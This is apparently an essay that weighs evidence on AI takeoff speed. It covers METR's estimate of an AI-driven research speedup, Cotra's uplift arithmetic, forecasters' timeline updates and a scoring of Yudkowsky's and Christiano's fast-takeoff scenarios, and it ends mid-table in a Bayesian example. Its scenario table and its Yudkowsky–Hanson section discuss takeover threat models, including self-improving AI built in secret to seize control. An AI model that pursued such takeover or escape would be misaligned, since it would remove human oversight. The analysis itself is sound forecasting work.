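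In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

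At the end of November, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, in an interview quoted by The News International. This seems to contradict the report, but he gave no measurement, and the situation may have changed between the report and the interview. Both statements can also be true, because if good ideas were becoming harder to find, AI might have done a lot of useful work just to keep the index rising at its old rate. Steady progress therefore doesn't prove that AI contributes little, although it does limit how strong the feedback can have been.

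Records of discoveries could provide a check that doesn't depend on the companies' benchmarks. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush in METR's *Notes*, looks at public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. More discoveries in mathematics or cybersecurity would mainly show that AI had become good at those subjects. The records for algorithms bear more directly on the feedback loop, because better algorithms can make AI more efficient.

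### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, the uplift must be well above two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates in three steps that the uplift is about ten. She works for METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates software from hardware. Suppose each contributed one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two to four while hardware still contributes one, software has to contribute three times as much as before. If software had contributed two thirds of the total, it would have to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

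The second step separates labour from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes they matter equally, so research effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute. If compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise fourfold to double the pace of software progress, and ninefold to triple it.

The third step allows for the same uplift bringing less progress a few months later, because ideas get harder to find. Cotra therefore raises the estimate from a range of four to nine to about ten, and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. An uplift of ten would be like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

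The first two steps are very sensitive to the starting figures. In the table below, software contributed half of the earlier progress, and labour and compute for experiments matter equally. The last column leaves out the third step.

| Speed-up of all progress | Share due to AI | AI's effect on the pace of software progress | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3-fold | 9 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 2.4-fold | 6 |
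| 1.9 | 50% | 1.9-fold | 3.6 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.6-fold | 2.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 4.2-fold | 18 |

All the values in these combinations are within the range of METR's estimates except AI's share, which is above the range in the first row and below it in the third. The third row uses a share close to the upper limit that Tadepalli suggests. The uplift before the third step could therefore be anything from about three to eighteen. In every row it exceeds the speed-up of overall progress, as Cotra concluded.

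The third step can make a much larger difference than Cotra's rounding suggests. In July, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year and that the returns to research, *r*, equal 1. Under these assumptions, if software progress suddenly doubles in speed, the uplift needed is 4 at first, 12 after six months and 36 after a year. If it triples in speed, the uplift needed starts at 9 and reaches 81 after six months. An uplift of ten therefore fits a doubling that has lasted about five months. It fits a tripling that has lasted as long only if returns are higher or research compute has grown faster than before.

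A steeper but straight line on the AECI chart would then mean that, if AI is the only cause, the uplift is growing rapidly. If the uplift stopped growing, progress would slow back towards its earlier pace. A steady uplift alongside a lasting doubling of the pace of progress would therefore be good reason to look for another cause, such as reinforcement learning or more compute for experiments.

The second step also assumes that labour can replace compute fairly well. In the earlier table on the elasticity of substitution, σ, unlimited labour could at most double research effort if σ was 0.5, so no amount of AI labour could have tripled the pace of software progress. If σ was 0.9, ten times the labour would raise effort 2.9-fold, almost as much as Cotra's formula implies. So if METR is right about how much AI has contributed, either compute has been less of a bottleneck than the most pessimistic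 estimates suggested, or AI has helped researchers learn more from each experiment. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic eased the bottleneck by adding chips.

Cotra's argument also assumes that if AECI grows twice as fast, effective compute is growing twice as fast. But a new training method could change how many AECI points each doubling of effective compute adds. If large-scale reinforcement learning made each doubling add more points, AECI would rise faster without researchers becoming more productive. This is nostalgebraist's objection, and if it is right, every figure in the table would be lower.

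Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public can't assess this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Can researchers tell how much faster they work?

Cotra finds it encouraging that Anthropic's staff report an uplift close to her estimate. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, employees said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

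The reported figures have risen quickly. An earlier Anthropic document gave a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users, according to the forum user wunan, who suspected the numbers were inflated. The document Anthropic published with Mythos Preview put the uplift at about 4. The rise from 2 to 12 probably reflects a real improvement in the tools, but the polls asked different groups of people in different ways, so the size of the rise is a poor measure of that improvement.

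People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a METR trial of AI tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools of late 2026 are far better, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the trial still shows that skilled people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. A person who watches an agent finish a day's coding in ten minutes may not subtract the hours spent checking the code, or may count time as saved on work that nobody would otherwise have done.

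METR (2026) examined one of these surveys in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had used the answers to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR thought the answers provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk from those models was very low, but for other reasons.

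The survey for Mythos Preview had similar weaknesses. Four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. If two of them had answered differently, the share would have fallen from 22% to 11%. METR (2026) noted in July that the Mythos Preview document urged great caution in interpreting its fourfold figure, as did a METR report that had put the self-reported gain at about 2.

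Records of finished work don't depend on people's memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much approved code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that AI coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

In a simple model, coding and other work combine to produce research, and coding always takes the same share of a researcher's time. If agents make coding eight times as productive, total output rises by a factor of 8 raised to the power of that share. Output therefore doubles if coding takes a third of the time, and rises by a factor of about 2.8 if it takes half.

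Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as before 2025, and that AI doesn't use more lines to do the same job. If half of the new lines were padding, the amount of useful code would have grown fourfold, and the uplift would be about 1.6, assuming coding is a third of the work. Kwa's method covers only coding agents, so it leaves out help with choosing experiments or interpreting results. It can therefore support an uplift of around two from coding, but it can't confirm the factor of ten that Cotra infers from the pace of progress.

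## Did forecasts based on earlier trends predict the acceleration of 2026?

Before METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled, several forecasters published predictions with specific dates for the pace of AI research. Some relied mainly on earlier trends, and others explicitly modelled the feedback loop. Nearly all of them, including those who modelled the loop, expected a smaller speedup than METR found.

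### AI 2027 and its grades

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research more and more through 2026 and 2027. AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They based the scenario on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert advice. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they expected progress to be slower than in the scenario.

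Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's first nine months. For each measure they calculated a pace, where 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
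| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Uplift in software research | rising | behind pace |

Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% if individual predictions are averaged instead of categories. METR's time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the forecasters' published curve, but that curve contained an error. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve.

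An outside check, the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), gave a more favorable result. It found that everything the scenario placed in August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, one month late. But the scenario was only five months old at the end of August, so a one-month delay means progress ran at about 83% of the predicted pace.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the progress forecast for the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would take 32 months, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected companies to add staff and training compute more slowly in future, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they raised their grade for the pace of progress from 65% to about 75% of the prediction. If both grades are averages since publication, progress in the first half of 2026 ran at about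 90% of the predicted pace.

### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts several times during 2026. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first, the group's model relied on METR's time horizon, measured here as the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. A forecaster has to choose what time horizon an Automated Coder would need and how quickly the horizon doubles.

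In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and of the horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years of work to one. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, who changed his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

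By a rough calculation, these choices shift the forecast by almost two years. The best internal models could then do just under two hours of work at 80% reliability, according to Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take ten more doublings. At Kokotajlo's new rate, that would take 40 months, until August 2029. Under his old assumptions, it would take until the middle of 2031. The full model gives earlier dates, partly because it includes the speedup in progress as AI helps with research.

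No one knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any would be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added a method based on coding uplift. The method subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that zero means no help, and assumes the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The remainder would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the arrival of an Automated Coder in May 2028.

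The starting value of 2 was a compromise between conflicting estimates. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher whose model of software progress appeared earlier, privately estimated 1.7 for research labour as a whole. Anthropic's staff reported 4.

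A third method used AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The combined medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The ranges were very wide, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to 2070.

METR published its assessment less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used its figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The forecasters also found that the speedup came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, which reaches 1.7 in about April 2027.

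The forecasters now think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers it would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures in which the speedup was 1.7 in November, and gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gives July or September. The February date should be treated with particular caution because it comes from the few simulations that matched the November speedup, which the model had treated as very unlikely. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks such updates go in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of such AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

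### Forecasters who expected less

Greenblatt estimated in April 2026 that AI tools helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times as fast would, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. But he thought the tools made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast as it would have been without them, partly because research labour includes more than engineering.

In his model, a speedup in research labour produces a smaller speedup in overall progress. If all research labour goes 1.5 times as fast, software progress goes 1.25 times as fast, because labour has an exponent of 0.55. If software accounts for 70% of overall progress, which is within the range he gave, overall progress goes about 1.18 times as fast as before.

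According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt had already raised some of his forecasts. In an update that Redwood Research published in the spring, he had gone from expecting slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting faster progress. One of his errors was to underestimate the time horizon on software tasks that AI can easily check for itself. He had expected it to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but it was about 20 times as long.

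An earlier survey concerned a larger acceleration. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting contests. It asked them to estimate the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

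The participants also made forecasts assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Better scores on day-long research tasks would have given either group little new information, because many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

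These forecasts can't be scored yet. A doubling at one company over one year doesn't meet the threshold, and the last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027. METR treats the results as only suggestive because the sample was small and unrepresentative, and participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. Both groups thought faster growth in physical compute was an unlikely cause of acceleration, which is consistent with what METR later found at Anthropic.

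### Behind on benchmarks, ahead on research

Reality was behind *AI 2027* on most measures in July but ahead of it on research speedup in November. Part of the explanation is that the July grades measure total progress since April 2025, so a slow start keeps them low for a long time, while the speedup measures how fast AI is improving now. The grades also cover the whole industry, including company valuations and data centres, whereas the speedup comes from one company's internal models.

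AI also seems to have helped with research more than its scores suggested. In August 2026 the forecasters put the overall pace of progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. At that pace, the world in November 2026 was where the scenario had placed it between May and September 2026. But the estimated research speedup matched what the scenario described for April 2027. In the toy model, *f*, the effect of better AI on research effort, was larger than the scenario assumed for AI of that ability.

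Other forecasters made a similar mistake. In a survey of predictions for 2025 that Epoch AI helped analyse, respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it scored only 81%. Yet they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Benchmark scores were a poor guide to how useful people would find the models.

Uplift, the measure most relevant to the feedback loop, was behind the scenario's pace in February, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. But rapid growth in uplift is hard to see while uplift is close to 1. If AI makes researchers 10% faster, doubling that gain makes them only 20% faster, but doubling it four times makes them 2.6 times as fast as they would be without AI.

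Surveys of Anthropic's staff were an earlier sign of the acceleration. The coding uplift they reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026. Allowing for the unusually large jump in capability at Claude Mythos, the AI Futures Project estimated that the amount of uplift above 1 was doubling every 3.5 months. Starting from 4 in April, uplift would reach about 11 in October at that rate, close to the 12 that staff reported in informal polls that month. Kokotajlo's more cautious values imply an uplift of only about 2.4 by early November.

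Such surveys have known weaknesses, and the choice of trend also benefits from hindsight, since the uncorrected doubling time of two months would have given 25. Still, the surveys were an attempt to measure how much AI was contributing to research, which benchmark scores don't do.

### Which approach did better?

The table compares the forecasts with the speedup that the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's assessment.

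| Forecast | Speedup due to AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The old capability trend continues | none |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | less than a 4% chance of 1.7 or more |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | reaches 1.7 around April 2027 |
| Estimate based on METR's assessment | 1.7 |

If the estimate is right, forecasts that accounted for AI's help with research did better than plain extrapolation, because they predicted some acceleration. *AI 2027* came closest, but it was too optimistic about benchmarks, so its accuracy on research speedup may be partly luck. The more careful models that followed it did worse. They included a feedback loop, but their results depended on estimates of current uplift that were poor and probably too low. Cotra notes that the new evidence points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected.

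The ranking depends heavily on METR's central estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speedup were only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be 1.24, in the middle of Greenblatt's range. The estimate that included models from other developers was 1.4, and the same calculation puts AI's contribution at 1.32. If Anthropic was mostly getting a late benefit from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, the forecasts of a small AI contribution could be right even though the overall pace of progress doubled.

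Simply extrapolating the earlier trend also worked well at Google DeepMind, whose internal index kept rising at a steady rate. Anthropic is so far the only company whose overall speedup outsiders have assessed with access to internal data. A single year is also too short to distinguish a lasting feedback effect from a temporary burst.

The forecasters' errors are not independent evidence of a strong loop either, because all the forecasts above look too low by comparison with the same METR report, which the AI Futures Project calls the biggest single influence on its November update. If the evidence that Anthropic redacted overstated AI's contribution, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project's August model were both closer to the truth than they now appear.

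## Which fast-takeoff scenarios has the record already counted against?

People use "fast takeoff" for several scenarios that imply different things about the years before AI takes over its own research. The record counts against scenarios in which those years would have looked very different from what we have seen, but it is little evidence either way about scenarios in which progress stays fairly steady until the feedback loop becomes strong.

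In the table, "contradicted" means that a condition the scenario depends on failed to hold, and "weakened" means that something happened that the scenario's supporters thought unlikely. "Untouched" means that the scenario and a gradual takeoff imply much the same history so far.

| Scenario | Supporters | Expected before full automation | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small team builds self-improving AI in secret | Yudkowsky, 2011 | Insight matters more than computing power | Large companies lead, with enormous computing power | Contradicted |
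| One insight takes AI from useless to superhuman | Yudkowsky, in a weaker form | No useful systems | Years of increasingly useful systems | Contradicted |
| AI has little effect until shortly before the end | Yudkowsky, 2021 | The economy stays on trend | Large effects on software and mathematics, no jump in world output | Weakened |
| AI research resists automation, then falls at once | Yudkowsky, 2021, in part | People do nearly all the research | AI does a growing share | Contradicted |
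| AI passes human level without lingering there | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Little time near human level | Years near human level, with uneven abilities | Weakened |
| Progress accelerates over months after full automation | Good, *AI 2027* | A modest speedup at most | A speedup at Anthropic | Untouched |
| A new kind of AI overtakes language models | Byrnes | Smooth progress in language models | Fairly smooth progress | Untouched |

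### The secret project

In November 2008, in the post that opens his volume with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. Its staff improve their tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the results to themselves until they can take over most industries. Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But better tools never made the team productive enough to outpace everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community.

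Yudkowsky expected AI to be different. In a 2011 debate printed in the same volume, he predicted that a single research project would cross the threshold of intelligence with a one-of-a-kind prototype. He thought success depended on bright researchers and good methods rather than "warm computers". When an audience member asked whether this project would be a team in a basement that released nothing until it could take over the world, Yudkowsky agreed.

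The AI industry has turned out much closer to Hanson's picture. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that the two companies announced the same score within days of each other. An OpenAI researcher credited the company's result to a small team with an idea that few people believed in, but that team used a large company's models and chips. Today's leading systems needed far more computing power than any basement could hold, though a small group may still make a decisive discovery.

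### One missing piece

In the same debate, Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a phone number, where dialing 90% of the digits correctly doesn't get you through to 90% of the person. If AI worked like this, a system with nearly all the right parts would be useless until someone added the last one. But people found language models useful for writing and programming years before the models could carry out research.

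Yudkowsky's own position was more flexible. In his 2021 dialogue with Christiano, he allowed that earlier AI systems might make money, but doubted that the most profitable kind would lead directly to the dangerous kind. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Companies were spending billions on better software of all kinds, but no other team of about 15 people with Google's chips was trying to build that particular system. He therefore expected the first path to powerful AI to lie somewhat outside the areas getting most of the money. So far, the systems that come closest to automating AI research have come from the centre of the industry. That weakens his version but doesn't contradict it, because someone could still find a better approach elsewhere.

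### Little effect until the end

Yudkowsky also expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until the world ended abruptly. He argued that regulation would block most of the gains from moderately clever AI. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would save little time when approval takes years. Christiano predicted that investors would put trillions of dollars into AI first, and that revenues would probably reach trillions too. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

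Spending has moved a long way toward what Christiano predicted but has not reached it yet. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent roughly $10 billion a year on AI research. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue alone was about twice that. The effect on science is even harder to dismiss. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said in July 2025 that it was obviously not clear that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was coming soon. Sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported.

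World output, however, has not visibly left its trend, so Yudkowsky's claim about economic growth has held up so far. Christiano thought it very likely that output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky had also said he would be only mildly surprised if AI became "a pretty big deal" within ten years without becoming truly general. The broader claim that AI would hardly matter is much harder to defend, unless the end is so near that the last few years count as "shortly before" it.

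### Research as the last job to fall

In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that AI could easily match people at work like biological research without being a whole mind that could also learn many other jobs. When Christiano said in 2021 that AI would gradually automate AI research, Yudkowsky replied that AI doing all of it sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. The simplest form of this view implies that people will do the research until general intelligence arrives and takes over everything at once.

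That form is wrong, because AI already does part of Anthropic's research with little supervision while people still set the priorities. But Yudkowsky was talking about all of the research. The remaining tasks, such as deciding which problems deserve attention, might depend on one missing ability and be automated together, in which case automation would finish suddenly after a gradual start.

### Scenarios about what comes later

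Good's argument suggests that AI progress would accelerate over months once AI research is fully automated, and *AI 2027* describes this scenario in detail. Evidence from years when people still did much of the research can't contradict it. If AI caused the speedup of 2026, that fits the scenario, but it also fits a feedback loop too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

Christiano forecasts that the pace of research will double at shorter and shorter intervals, which is closer to this scenario than the usual labels suggest. He is considered a gradualist because he expects visible economic change first.

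Byrnes's scenario is also untouched, since he expects smooth progress in language models right up to the moment when something else overtakes them.

### How often do technologies jump?

Past technologies give a base rate for how often a single advance produces a sudden leap. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each trend, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, an invention that takes it to 800 delivers 100 years of progress in 5, so it arrives 95 years early.

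The group called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-defined trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. They include the first nuclear weapons, the Pyramid of Djoser and the telegraph cable of 1858, which could carry a short message across the Atlantic in hours, while ships took over a week. Such jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends and on average accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

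The 32% is a loose upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, starting from around ninety suggestions of possible cases. A separate forum post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would meet the AI Impacts standard, as the post assumes, the share falls to 8%.

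It isn't obvious how to turn these figures into a probability for AI. The average trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which would mean a 1% chance per decade, but some trends include thousands of years in which very little happened. Jumps of this kind made up 1.4% of new data points. At that rate, a measure of AI that set twenty new records would have about a 25% chance of at least one such jump.

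The survey may also miss jumps that would matter in AI. It counted a jump only if it was worth more than ten years of earlier progress, so nine years of AI progress made overnight would not qualify. It found no such jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012, but the AlexNet comparison used only two years of earlier results.

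Some of the jumps were predictable from other measurements, so, as with Fermi's pile, the amount of warning depended on what was measured. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the record for passenger ships. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles, which coast most of the way and so have to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Someone who watched rockets improve could have predicted that jump in speed.

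These cases are relevant to the claim that one insight could transform AI. They are much less relevant to an explosion driven by automated research, because none of these technologies did the research that improved it.

### The Olympiad odds

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of 2021 looking for a bet that could be settled before the end of the world, and found very little. They disagreed most clearly about whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, recorded his probability as less than 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%. Christiano gave less than 4% to AI solving the hardest problem. He had raised his estimate for gold after looking at past exams, because in some years a contestant could win gold without solving the hardest problems.

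Other forecasters were also sceptical. In July 2021, their median forecast for AI's first IMO gold medal was 2043, according to figures quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The forecast moved to 2029 a year later and to 2026 by July 2024.

AI won gold in 2025, the last year that counted. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit, scoring 35 points out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the answers. A year earlier, the company's specialised systems had scored 28 points, enough for silver, but had needed two to three days of computation and experts to translate the problems. In 2025, neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under the rule Christiano had set in advance. A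 prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

The win is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's judgement. He had thought AI about twice as likely to win gold as Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky about twice as much weight as Christiano. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained only about 10% in relative weight, because both of them expected failure. Christiano later withdrew his recommendation to use this calculation, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

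He had also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the slow growth of models does. But he thought the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous, because companies had invested little in automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to break. The gold medal result also came a year after a silver, so it was not a leap from nothing. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were of easy to medium difficulty and didn't require new capabilities.

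The bets that Yudkowsky and Christiano failed to agree on are just as informative. Yudkowsky named three things he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he was: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling in four years or less before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect the first, and expected the second only after people had faced the main risks from AI. He was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was about to end.

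### Did the theory change to fit the evidence?

Critics say that fast-takeoff views have survived only because their supporters restated them when progress turned out smoother than expected. Christiano made a version of this complaint to Yudkowsky in 2021. He thought that Yudkowsky's views, as far as they predicted anything about 2015 to 2020, had been more wrong than right. He also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised the other side, arguing that people who want credit for a surprise must say beforehand what they expect.

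Yudkowsky replied that his more confident claims were about a later stage, after AI's turbulent early development. Until then, he thought almost anything could happen. Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if large numbers of programmers adopted it within two. Christiano's guess implies at most about $320 million in 2026, which looks far too low now that AI writes most of the code at leading companies. Yudkowsky had allowed for rapid adoption but had not predicted it.

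A post by Yudkowsky dated 3 December 2008, reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, helps to settle the dispute. In it, Yudkowsky listed three developments that his theory permitted. In one, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that does many tasks well but can't improve itself. They improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability. The mind may already use so much hardware that adding more doesn't set off an intelligence explosion. This is a good description of language models before they began to contribute to AI research. Yudkowsky thought this scenario less likely than the alternatives and wrote that it "would count as a hit against me to some degree".

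The defenders are therefore right that he left room for smooth progress long before it happened, but the critics are also right that this progress counts against him, because he said so himself. His position on this hardly changed between 2008 and 2021. He did change his mind about computing power, which he had played down in 2011. By 2021 his examples included a company investing $100 million to scale up a promising system.

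The same standard applies to the surprises Yudkowsky cited, such as AlphaGo and GPT-3. If his theory allows both smooth progress and sudden jumps before the feedback loop takes hold, they are little evidence for an explosion later. They can still count against his opponents' more specific expectations. In 2008 Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be predicting a large population of specialised AIs that traded skills, though he warned that he might have misunderstood. Single models that can program, translate and do mathematics don't fit that prediction well. Hanson also thought in 2011 that computer copies of human brains were the most likely route to machines with human abilities, and AI has advanced a great deal without them.

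Yudkowsky's 2008 post also describes outcomes that should not happen if his theory is right, and AI is now close enough to test them. In one, programmers push an AI to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart person and then somewhat higher, and its abilities keep rising smoothly. AI has already done this in parts of mathematics, though it remains weaker than experts at choosing research problems. In another, an AI improves itself until it is as capable as a very smart person and then gets no further. If AI comes to do all of its own research and progress stays steady or stalls, the theory will have failed by the standard he set.

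## How far should the present data shift credence between gradual and fast scenarios?

How much the present data should change someone's mind depends on how likely they thought each takeoff scenario was beforehand and how probable the data are under each one. Bayes' rule combines these into a new credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability.

### Likelihood ratios

Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has either flu or a cold and thinks both equally likely. If 90% of people with flu run a fever but only 30% of people with a cold do, a fever is three times as probable with flu. This factor is the likelihood ratio, and the doctor should multiply the old odds by it:

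new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Even if smooth progress fits a gradual takeoff perfectly, it is no evidence for one if it fits a fast takeoff equally well. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have flu or one other illness. If fever is three times as likely with flu, a fever raises the probability of flu from 50% to 75%. But if both illnesses cause coughing equally often, a cough leaves the probability at 50%, and so does a week of careful notes about the cough.

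### A worked example

The example compares three hypotheses:

- G (gradual): the transition takes years, even once AI does the research.
- F (fast after automation): progress is fairly steady while people do the research, but the transition takes months or less once AI does it.
- D (early jump): AI leaps far ahead while people still do nearly all the research.

All the probabilities here are illustrative, and readers can put in their own. Each hypothesis starts at one third.

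The first piece of evidence is that progress stayed fairly smooth up to the end of 2025. Someone who believed D might have given each year a 20% chance of a leap, which makes the chance of ten years without one 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.1. Smooth progress should be about equally likely under G and F, because the feedback loop hardly affects the pace while people do nearly all the research. The estimate is 0.8 for G and 0.7 for F, since a strong loop might already have accelerated progress a little.

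The second piece of evidence is an acceleration in 2026 that AI caused. A strong feedback loop is more likely than a weak one to have a large effect before automation is complete, so F gets 0.4 and G gets 0.2. D also gets 0.4, because people who expect an early jump usually also expect strong feedback.

| Hypothesis | Starting credence | Probability of smooth progress | Credence after 2025 | Probability of AI-driven acceleration | Credence after 2026 |
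|---|---|---|---|---|---|
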